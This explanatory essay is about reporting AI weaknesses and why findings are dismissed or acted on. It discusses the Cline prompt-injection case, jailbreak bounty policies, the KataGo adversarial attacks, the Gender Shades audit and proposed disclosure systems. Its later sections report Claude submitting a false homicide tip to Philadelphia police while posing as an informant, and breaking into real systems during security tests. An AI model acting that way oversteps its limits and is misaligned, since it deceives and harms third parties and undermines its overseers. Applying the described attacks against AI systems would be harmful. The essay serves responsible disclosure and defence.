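The line between users and third parties is not always clear. The attacker tricked an assistant that Cline ran for its own staff, and most of the people who received OpenClaw had probably never heard of that assistant. They were third parties to the AI system that failed, but they were also Cline's customers, so Khan could warn them by posting about a product they knew they had installed.

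## Why are some findings dismissed and others acted on?

Cline left Adnan Khan's report unanswered for 39 days, while the US government acted within about a day of hearing about Amazon's jailbreak. On the public evidence, Cline's weakness was more dangerous, so the seriousness of a finding doesn't fully explain how people respond to it.

People who dismiss a finding usually say that the attack succeeds only on a technicality or needs unrealistic access, or that the weakness is already known, doesn't affect ordinary use or is inherent to the product. Any of these can be a good reason, depending on who is at risk.

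### When a dismissal is sound

Critics can fairly call an attack a technicality if it depends on a condition that doesn't exist where people use the system. The pass attack, for example, depended on a scoring rule that the Online Go Server doesn't offer. The objection fails if the attacker can create the condition. For example, a bank's chatbot might reveal other people's account details only when someone writes to it in Welsh. Few customers would do so, but a thief could write in Welsh to get those details.

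Dismissing one attack is also different from dismissing the research behind it. Some Go players were right that the pass attack didn't matter to them, but wrong to conclude that the researchers had found nothing of interest. Most of the forum accepted that this conclusion was wrong once the cyclic attack appeared.

The objection that attackers lack access to a model is stronger if they need that access every time they use an attack, rather than only to find it. Finding the cyclic attack took a copy of KataGo and a lot of computing, but Kellin Pelrine could then use it by hand against a bot on someone else's computer. If an attack instead requires changing the numbers inside a model that never leaves the developer's servers, an outsider poses little threat, though an employee might be able to do it.

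A developer can reasonably refuse to pay for a report of a weakness that is already known. But that earlier knowledge helps users only if it gave somebody a way to prevent the failure. If the weakness is still unfixed, a duplicate report is a reason to fix it sooner, because it shows that more than one person can find it.

If a weakness rarely appears in ordinary use, that is a reason to worry less about accidents, but not about attacks. Vulnerable rings of stones are rare in ordinary games of Go, but an opponent who knows the method can try to build one every time. Ordinary use can also change, as it did when developers connected language models to people's email.

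### What practitioners made of the research

Sometimes a finding has no effect because nobody knows what to do about it. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations. Researchers had by then been publishing ways to fool classifiers for well over a decade, but 25 of the 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems and wanted guidance. They worried most about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

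These organisations had no routine for turning a research paper into work for an engineer, whereas a report of an ordinary software flaw usually leads to a repair that someone can install. Their inaction didn't reflect a considered judgement that the attacks were harmless. The sample was small, and Microsoft chose whom to interview, so the figure of 25 in 28 doesn't describe industry as a whole.

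Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023). Organisations that had faced threats, or thought they were likely targets, had more defences in place. This suggests that experience of attacks persuades people more than publications do. But organisations with better security may also notice more attacks, and a survey at one point in time can't separate the two explanations.

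Other researchers thought practitioners had good reasons for their lack of interest. In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", also from 2023, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers mostly use simple tricks. Academic attacks often rely on a model's gradient, whereas criminals trying to get a fake login page past a detector used tricks such as blurring or cropping the company's logo. A security team with a limited budget would have been right to deal with blurred logos first.

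That is an argument about priorities. A mathematical attack can reveal a weakness that someone later exploits with an easier method, as Pelrine did. Grosse and colleagues found some support for both sides in a further survey of 271 practitioners, published in 2024. The six most studied kinds of attack were all possible in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more information than they normally would.

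These studies are now mainly of historical interest. Anyone who can type can try a jailbreak or a prompt injection, so the objection about unrealistic access doesn't apply to many of the attacks AI developers face today. AI agents can also do some of the technical work that once required an expert.

### Which reports do AI companies accept?

More recent evidence comes from companies' published rules for reporting weaknesses. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies whose products make substantial use of AI. The sample came from product lists by the research firm Gartner and excluded businesses that merely put a chatbot on their website.

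A search found no public way to report a weakness at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 21 companies gave little more than an email address. About 40% ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports, and 16% had a formal policy but offered no payment.

Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. The share was higher among model developers, at 48%. Only seven companies rejected all reports about AI, while 115 accepted security reports but had not updated their policies to cover AI. Some of those 115 may still act on reports about AI. For example, the maker of the coding tool Cursor fixed a prompt injection weakness although its policy doesn't mention AI. But someone who finds a weakness can't know this in advance and may not report it.

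The companies that did mention AI were much more willing to accept some kinds of weakness than others:

| Weakness | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Confident false statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

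The companies that took a position were most willing to accept reports of harm that would count as a security failure in any software. They were also keen to hear about model extraction, which threatens their own property. They were least willing to accept reports about what a model says. The numbers are small, and they exclude the many companies that took no position.

Among the companies that explained their exclusions, eight said finders had not shown enough harm, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said the failure wasn't reproducible and four said the risk was low. Two said they couldn't patch the weakness.

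Asking for evidence of harm is reasonable, because it tells the finder what to supply. Demanding reproducibility is fair if it means asking for a measured success rate, but too strict if the failure has to happen every time, since an attacker can keep trying. Calling a behaviour "expected" shows only that the developer knows about it, and a customer may still not expect it.

Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and because preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason is a good answer to a customer who fears that a stranger's jailbreak will expose their data, but it leaves out the third parties whom jailbreaks mainly endanger.

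### Is the weakness inherent to the product?

Google's second reason is a version of the claim that some weaknesses are inherent. OpenAI similarly argued that model safety problems don't suit a bug bounty because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". In favour of this view, Piao and colleagues note that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in an abusive letter.

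A developer bears less responsibility for misuse when its product adds little to the harm. A spellchecker, for example, hardly makes an abusive letter worse. A language model can also write the letter, find suitable victims and adapt the text to each of them, so its developer bears more responsibility.

If a weakness is inherent, a company that already admits it can't fully solve the problem has a good reason not to pay for every new example of it. But customers still need a warning, because they decide which files and tools to connect to the model.

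A Google policy says that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features", a phrase Piao and colleagues use in the title of their study, and directs finders to a dedicated channel for reporting them. OpenAI and seven other companies also keep AI problems out of their main programmes but offer another, unpaid way to report them. Anthropic has gone further by running a bounty for universal jailbreaks. These developers face much the same technical problem but have chosen different policies, so the difficulty of fixing jailbreaks can't be the whole reason for excluding them.

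### How the policies changed

Piao and colleagues also used archived pages to track AI-related changes in the policies, and counted 205 by 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025. In the earliest, from December 2018, Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty.

Their next example, that the software company Asana began accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020, is doubtful because Simon Willison did not give the weakness that name until September 2022. The date is probably wrong, or the archived entry doesn't show when Asana added the term.

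Companies rarely changed their rules on AI until 2023, when seven did. At least 20 did so in 2024, and 13 of those added AI weaknesses to the reports they would accept. More than 15 made changes in the first eight months of 2025, and seven of those addressed AI weaknesses for the first time. Over the whole period, 38% of the changes concerned what companies would accept and 19% concerned what they would exclude.

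The rules were therefore moving towards acceptance, but this doesn't show that companies were repairing more weaknesses, because the study covers public policies and not what happens after a report arrives. It also doesn't cover invitation-only programmes or companies' own testing.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the recorded incidents involving companies in the study, yet only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The incident records rely heavily on the press, which probably makes these visible failures look more common than they are. Even so, people who find discrimination in an AI product often can't use the company's reporting programme and may have to publish to get a response.

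### Face analysis: an audit followed by repairs

In the best-known example, large improvements followed publication. In early 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The programs guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The audit tested them on 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, for whom every program's error rate was below 1%.

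The researchers had sent the companies their results before publication, which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later compared to coordinated disclosure in computer security. All three companies released new versions of their programs within seven months of the audit. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on new versions of the three programs and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos.

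| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | The same, August 2018 | Error rate for all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Every named company did better in August 2018 than either of the two that weren't named. This fits the idea that publicity made companies act, as does the speed of the new releases. However, IBM's program still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women, so being named didn't guarantee a thorough fix.

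The comparison can't show how much of the improvement publicity caused, mainly because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31% in August, but its earlier rate is unknown. If it had been 60%, Amazon's program would have improved by almost 29 percentage points without being named, nearly as much as Face++'s. If it had been 31% all along, the program would not have improved.

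The study also covered only five companies, and the researchers hadn't chosen at random which ones to name. Some of the named companies may already have been working on new versions. The second test used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have improved its score by concentrating on similar pictures. That would still have helped some customers, but less than you'd expect from the table.

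Amazon disputed the results, saying that guessing someone's gender was a different task from recognising who they were, and that the researchers hadn't tested its latest software. The first objection was a fair reply to anyone who used the error rates to estimate how often police would identify the wrong person, but it didn't address the risk to customers who used the product to classify gender. The latest software could have been better, but the researchers had tested a product that Amazon was selling at the time.

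Several things made *Gender Shades* hard to ignore. It compared competitors on the same test, so customers could see whose program was worst. Each company could repeat the test and had an obvious remedy, which was to train on a wider range of faces. It was also easy to picture the people the programs failed. A jailbreak report usually lacks some of these features, since the finder may test only one company's model and the victims may be people nobody can name. These features plausibly explain the difference in response, but one successful audit can't show which mattered most.

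### Shin Jin-seo's victory over KataGo

Communities also decide which successes to celebrate. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. He earned a car and 250 million won in fees and prize money.

The terms favoured Shin. According to the Korean newspaper report *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (이, 2026), he began each game with two stones already on the board. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026).

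Two stones are worth about 18 points at the start. Even with that advantage, professionals usually lose to the strongest programs. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that another program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual online games when it gives its opponent two stones. Before the match, most observers thought a single win would be a success for Shin, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

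### Did Shin use the ring weakness?

Morse told Lantz that KataGo's weakness with rings "was not at all part of" how Shin won, and accounts of the games support this. In the third game, the computer estimate of Shin's chance of winning stayed at 99% or higher throughout, whereas KataGo typically predicts that it will win until late in a cyclic attack. Shin avoided large fights, built up territory and won by 11.5 points, although KataGo had recovered about seven points of its initial deficit.

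The second game was closer. Shin won by 4.5 points after a difficult middle-game fight in which he thought for a time that he was losing. He had opened with the flying dagger, the complicated sequence that Go programs used to misplay. He chose it because it fills a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to make up its deficit, rather than to attack a known weakness.

Morse explained that Shin had also memorised the correct moves by studying KataGo's own recommendations. KataGo had no information about Shin's preparation, so it played into a sequence that would have been very hard for someone to work out at the board. Shin therefore exploited how KataGo works without needing it to misjudge the position. His moves would have been good against any opponent, whereas building a trap around a ring is a poor plan against anyone who sees it coming.

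### Which victories count?

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* wrongly said that Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo on 21 July. Pelrine had beaten it more than three years earlier, and Shin had already won the second game on 19 July.

Korean reports made narrower claims. After the second game, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) described Shin as the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, while noting the two-stone handicap. 이 called Shin the first professional to win two official games in a row against KataGo with that handicap since AI became much stronger. Pelrine's victories don't contradict either claim, because Pelrine is an amateur and those games were informal.

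In some ways Pelrine's results were more one-sided than Shin's, since Pelrine won even after giving a KataGo bot nine free stones, whereas Shin received two. Shin is far stronger than Pelrine, so the comparison is a poor guide to who plays better Go. But it does show that people don't decide whether a victory counts by wins and losses alone.

Morse gave Lantz several reasons for treating the ring attack differently. It would have been "lame" for Shin to use it, because anyone could. Morse also finds such attacks boring and thinks they are "not really about Go". These are good reasons if a match is meant to compare skill at Go, but they don't affect whether a stranger can beat somebody's bot.

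The coverage treated Shin's victory with a handicap as an achievement, since a handicap is a traditional way to make a game between unequal players competitive. But someone could also have dismissed the victory on a technicality. Besides the head start and the time limits, the organisers had not turned on a setting that makes KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. Morse thinks this setting could have changed the result of the second game.

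The sponsors have responded to it as well. Morse understands that they may turn on the handicap setting next year and let KataGo calculate during its opponent's turns. These changes would make the match harder, but they wouldn't test the ring weakness unless the human player chose to attack it.

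## How should a finding be reported, and to whom?

A careful report removes some of the usual reasons for dismissing a finding, though it can't guarantee that a developer or forum will take the finder seriously. Finders have several decisions to make, from whether the failure is real to whether, often months later, the repair worked.

### Confirming the failure

A finder should first repeat the failure, recording the system's version and settings, the exact input and every result, including attempts that didn't reproduce the failure. Cattell and colleagues would accept a report with a single example, but would let a developer reject one whose examples are unrepresentative. If someone tests a hiring model on 500 applications and reports only the 20 worst decisions, they have shown only that the model makes mistakes, which its developer already knew.

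More attempts also give a more precise success rate. If an attack works 3 times out of 10, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If it works 30 times out of 100, the range narrows to about 21% to 40%.

Collecting that much evidence takes time, and some failures are too serious to leave unreported in the meantime. Cattell and colleagues accept that a developer may not tolerate certain failures even once. If a clinic's chatbot shows one patient another patient's records, the finder should report it that day and send the success rate later.

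Testing can create risks of its own. Adnan Khan tested the weakness in Cline on a public copy of the project, and the attacker probably learned the method there. Testing on a private copy is safer. Someone testing a jailbreak should stop once the evidence is convincing, because each further success produces additional dangerous text.

### Searching for earlier reports

An earlier report may show that a fix already exists, or that attackers have known the method for months. The finder can look for one in the developer's notices, AI incident databases, research papers and user forums. The finder should search without asking publicly, since posting a screenshot to ask whether anyone has seen the weakness before may reveal the method.

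A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the finding is new. Developers keep most reports private, and experts don't always write down what they know in an obvious place. For example, some people who followed computer Go knew that programs misjudged rings of stones, but the researchers who produced the cyclic attack did not.

An hour's search for earlier examples is enough before telling the developer about a weakness. Claiming publicly that nobody has seen it before justifies a much longer search, because a single earlier example can discredit the whole account.

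The finder should also tell the developer whether the weakness is already public. Staff who handle reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide which reports to deal with first. Yet of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's asked for it.

### Identifying every affected system

A product's name rarely identifies the affected system precisely enough for a report. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, with different modes, and that people use it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. A jailbreak that works in one of these may fail in another. The user's location can also matter because laws differ.

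If the weakness may affect other companies' models, the finder has to decide whether to test them all before reporting it. Testing them all could take weeks and break several companies' rules. It is usually better to tell the first developer straight away and keep testing, unless its fix would reveal the weakness to people who could attack the other models.

A system may still be vulnerable to an attack that failed against it in a test. The program that the researchers trained to beat KataGo won few games against Leela Zero, and one reader concluded online that the attack was specific to KataGo. The reader withdrew the claim after learning that Kellin Pelrine had beaten Leela Zero by hand. A report should therefore list the systems on which the attack worked, those on which it failed, and those on which nobody has tried it.

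### Telling the developer: four proposals

Software companies have had decades to set up ways of receiving reports, but AI companies' reporting systems are patchy, and many don't cover jailbreaks. Four proposals since 2024 would change what finders send and who receives it.

Cattell and colleagues designed coordinated flaw disclosure for failures that aren't security holes, such as bias. The developer first publishes a "model card", a document describing the system's purpose and known limits. Someone who finds a flaw then submits sample inputs and outputs, says whether the error is a one-off or systematic, and explains how it contradicts the card.

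The developer reviews the report first. A finder whose report is rejected has traditionally had little choice but to publish, so Cattell and colleagues add an appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data that the developer won't show the finder. This access would help most when the developer replies that the finder's examples are unrepresentative, because often only the developer has the data to prove that.

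A drawback is that the developer writes the card. A vague card gives the finder little to contradict, and a long list of exclusions could leave a real danger outside the card's scope. Cattell and colleagues would limit this by having the card cover any use that becomes common, even one the developer never intended, but they don't say how many users make a use common. A trial at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, with an independent panel settling disputes, showed that the process can work at an organised event, but getting rival companies to accept an outside panel's rulings would be harder.

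*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by another group led by Shayne Longpre, put more emphasis on protecting the finder. It called for standard reports, rules of conduct for researchers, and disclosure programmes that cover more than security flaws and protect people who follow the rules from legal action. It also called for a shared way to get reports to everyone affected.

Researchers need legal protection because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its developer's usage policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that protections written for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks if a company excludes jailbreaks from its security programme. But if a developer promised protection without conditions, a criminal could claim to have been doing research. Rules of conduct let the developer distinguish researchers from criminals.

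FLARE-AI (2026) is a shared reporting form that Longpre and colleagues designed after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. Finders wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted detail. Existing forms ranged from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on one run by the research organisation MITRE. FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Most of the others depend on the answers to two early questions: whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, and whether someone could exploit it on purpose.

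A finder can download the finished report without FLARE-AI storing it, or send it to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once. Sending it to them together saves filling in a separate form for each, but the details could then leak from more places, so a finder with a dangerous jailbreak should be selective about who receives it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

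For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, publish their standards for judging severity, and share information with each other. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an agreed delay, it would help finders publish and would release figures on how long each developer took to fix the problems. Participating developers would pay for finders' rewards, so the clearinghouse would need firm rules to stop them from influencing its grades.

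| Proposal | What a report contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated flaw disclosure (2024) | Sample inputs and outputs, the type of error, and how it contradicts the model card | The developer, then an independent panel on appeal |
| *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) | A standard description of the flaw, from a researcher who follows agreed rules | The developer, and others affected through a shared system |
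| FLARE-AI (2026) | Six basic items, including the system, the flaw and its effects, plus optional evidence and steps to reproduce it | Whichever developers, coordinators and databases the finder selects |
| Jailbreak clearinghouse (2026) | Enough about the method and the model's answers for an expert to grade the danger | The clearinghouse, which tells affected developers and governments |

These proposals fit together fairly well. A finder could write a FLARE-AI report and send it to a clearinghouse, and a panel could settle disputes over its grade. For reports of bias, the panel is the most important part, because people may disagree about whether the system has failed at all. For a jailbreak that works on four companies' models, getting the report to all four matters more.

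Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic's channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks is open to anyone, requires no secrecy agreement and lets finders tell other affected developers. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones forbids participants from revealing jailbreaks without permission, even after they have been fixed. Finders should read the terms before sending anything, because an agreement with one company may prevent them from warning another.

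### When the developer does not answer

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The email included partly blacked-out evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

Such a silence is hard to interpret. The report may be waiting in a queue or may have reached the wrong team. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that developers may avoid acknowledging reports because a record of a known danger could later help someone sue them. They offer no evidence that this happened at SpaceXAI, but the possibility is a reason to get proof of delivery.

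The finder should try a second way to reach the developer within a few days, give a date for the next step and keep copies of everything. An outside coordinator such as CERT/CC can then contact the developer, and may know whom to ask. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have often had to go through people they knew inside a company, but most finders don't have such contacts.

If the company still hasn't answered, someone who has found a prompt injection weakness has good reason to warn users on the planned disclosure date, or earlier if attacks have begun. Someone who has found a jailbreak that helps people make weapons can report it to the government and to other affected developers. They can also say publicly that the company hasn't answered, but the prompt is still unsafe to publish.

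### Agreeing a delay

A developer who does answer will usually ask for time. The safe length of a delay depends on how quickly attackers could find the weakness and how soon users would get a repair, but the finder and developer can agree on terms without knowing either exactly. They need a publication date and a list of events that would bring it forward, such as an attack, a leak or someone else's announcement. They should also agree on what would justify an extension. A repair already in testing is a better reason than a general promise to look into the problem.

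Cattell and colleagues give the example of researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce its training data, told OpenAI privately, and published after 90 days. A deadline like this gives the developer time to prepare a fix but doesn't let it keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

Secrecy agreements can give a developer that power. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before it is repaired is dangerous, but they argue that secrecy agreements that also cover repaired jailbreaks mainly protect the company's reputation. Their argument seems right in most cases. A developer could reasonably keep a repaired prompt secret if a small change would make it work again, but that doesn't justify forbidding the finder from saying that the jailbreak existed.

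If a complete repair is unlikely, one solution is to set two dates. The finder could publish a general warning after 30 days, for example, and the two sides could decide six months later whether it is safe to release the method. Users would then hear about the danger even if the method stayed secret.

### Deciding what to withhold

A finder can reveal that a weakness exists, what it can lead to, how the attack works and what harmful material it produced. The first two are usually enough for users to decide whether to keep using a product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let secrecy agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers, provided finders could describe their work in general terms once the weakness was repaired or an agreed period had passed.

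Withholding the method makes a claim harder to check. Anyone could replay the cyclic attack's games and see KataGo lose, which helped persuade players who had dismissed the pass attack. The harm from publishing them was mostly some lost games. When publishing would do much more harm, a finder can show the full evidence to an independent expert and publish the expert's conclusion.

Some evidence shouldn't go into an ordinary report. Merely possessing child sexual abuse material, including material made by AI, can be illegal. If someone says that a flaw involves such material, FLARE-AI directs them to the proper authorities and blocks them from submitting the report through the system.

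A developer may also have to protect other organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That was reasonable, as long as the organisations received the full details.

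### Telling outsiders whom the failure affected

In one of those cases, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, posing as someone who might have information. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

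According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, and published its account two days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) also quotes them as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

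It matters how much of those 81 days was spent detecting the tip and how much reporting it, because better monitoring would shorten only the first delay. If Anthropic found the tip in early October, it told the police promptly but had been monitoring its model poorly. If it found the tip in August, it kept quiet for weeks.

The usual arguments for delay don't apply here. The police could throw the tip away without waiting for a repaired model, and telling them privately wouldn't have helped attackers. Anthropic needed only enough time to confirm that its model had sent the tip and to find the right person to call, which should take days at most.

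An AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to a spam folder (Wilson, 2026). This was lucky, because a detective who took it seriously could have wasted time or raised a family's hopes. Anthropic called the real-world impact of the cases in its account minimal. But a developer can't know from its own records whether somebody has acted on a false message, so it should notify the recipient before trying to judge the harm.

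A useful notice to an outsider gives the time of the event, the exact text the model sent, anything else the model did on the site, and a named contact for questions. The outsider should get it before the press does. Anthropic also briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites, but that briefing would not have helped a detective in Philadelphia.

### What the law requires

California and New York have set deadlines for reporting the most serious events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report such incidents within 72 hours.

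Under California's definition, these are mainly events that cause death or injury or make a catastrophe much more likely. An ordinary jailbreak or the Philadelphia tip would probably not count. The reports go to state authorities, so meeting the deadline doesn't ensure that affected outsiders hear anything.

### Writing the public account

Once the delay ends, the finder has to explain the weakness to people who will mostly read a headline and a paragraph. After the argument over the pass attack, one of the KataGo researchers wrote online that the scoring rules were something "in hindsight we could've done a better job explaining". The researcher then wrote that KataGo had been "trained to be aware of" the relevant rule, and a reader objected that including a rule in training doesn't guarantee that the program learns it.

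Much of this confusion was avoidable. An account of an attack should state in its first paragraph every condition the attack needs to work. The pass attack needed the computer scoring rule and a KataGo that used very little search.

The account should also list the affected versions. The name "KataGo" covers years of different networks, and players need to know whether theirs is affected. If nobody has tested the latest version, the account should include that too, because readers tend to assume that an old result still applies or that an update has fixed the problem.

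The report should then explain what access and resources an attacker needs, separating the resources needed to find the method from those needed to use it. A bot owner who heard only how much computing it took to find the cyclic attack might not expect a person to copy it by hand.

A success rate is hard to interpret without the conditions of the test. One newcomer to Go read that the trained program had beaten KataGo at ten million visits per move, and reasonably asked whether Pelrine had beaten a weakened version, since KataGo had used only 100,000 visits in one of Pelrine's wins. Readers needed a comparison for these figures, such as the far smaller number of visits at which KataGo becomes stronger than the best humans.

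Claims about what is new are easy to exaggerate. In early 2023, a post on the forum LessWrong claimed in its title that Go had been "un-solved". Readers objected that nobody had solved Go, since a game is solved only when the result of perfect play is known. The author had meant that programs had become better than any human, but accepted that most readers disagreed with this use of "solved" and changed the title to say that there were probably no superhuman Go programs.

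People could still dispute the new title, because KataGo would have beaten any professional who played normally. A title saying that strong amateurs could beat top Go programs by trapping a ring of stones would have been harder to misread. It would also have given people who run bots a reason to read on.

Finally, an account should cover who is exposed and what they can do. This often differs so much between groups that each needs its own notice. The two notices below are examples of what Go players could have read in February 2023, when work on the repair had begun.

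### A notice for people who review games

> KataGo and several other Go programs can rate a large ring of stones (a group that joins up with itself around enemy stones) as safe when the opponent is about to capture it. The mistake can favour either player. This rarely matters in games between people. KataGo's developer estimates that fewer than 1 game in 1,000 contains a large ring in real danger, so you don't need to stop using KataGo or recheck your old reviews. If your game does contain such a ring, you can check it by counting its liberties yourself and then playing the capture out on the board, because KataGo may not detect the danger until just before the ring is captured. More analysis time may not help. KataGo's newest networks have had some training on these positions, so the latest one is worth installing, but large rings still need checking by hand because the repair is incomplete.

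### A notice for server operators

> Players can beat strong KataGo bots by surrounding and capturing a large ring of the bot's stones. The method works under ordinary rules, so removing dead stones before scoring won't prevent it. A strong amateur used it to win 14 of 15 games against the top bot on KGS, without a computer's help. To copy it, a player needs an ordinary account, some published games and practice. We don't know how often weaker players succeed. Server operators can ask bot owners to install KataGo's newest network, which should make the known attacks harder but may not stop new variations. Until the owners do, operators could leave games against bots out of players' ranks. They can also look for accounts that do much better against bots than against people. Trapping a ring is legal in Go, so a win of this kind shouldn't be treated as cheating unless the server's rules forbid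 it.

The notice for reviewers leaves out the success rate because nobody is attacking a finished game. Operators need that rate to judge how urgent the problem is. Neither notice explains how to get KataGo to build a ring, although withholding this gives little protection once the games are public.

### Updating the account

Announcing too early that a weakness is fixed can do harm, because people stop taking precautions. Before announcing a repair, the developer or finder should try variations of the attack as well as the original. Majumdar and colleagues add that someone should check whether the repair has caused new problems. For example, training KataGo on rings made it underrate some safe rings for a time.

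Cattell and colleagues propose keeping the examples from every accepted report and retesting them at intervals, because a failure that disappears in one version of a model can return in the next. Retesting takes little work once it is automated, but it only detects the return of failures that somebody has already reported.

The server operators would have needed to update their notice at least twice, first to say that the newest KataGo no longer lost to the original trained program, and then to warn that, after more training, the program was winning most of its games again. Anyone who read only the first update would have thought the problem was over.

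Developers may also have to correct their account of what happened. In July 2026, after a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic described three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. SecurityWeek reports that the search had missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for an outside investigator. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January, and Anthropic published a new account in September.

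Waiting until September to publish would have avoided the correction but kept three known cases from the public for longer. It is better to publish early and say which records the search covered, so that readers know the count may rise.

If a repair fails, the finder should report the new result privately and agree with the developer on another delay before publishing. The second delay can usually be shorter, because the developer already understands the weakness. Users who relied on the repair need a warning in the meantime, even if it leaves out the new method.
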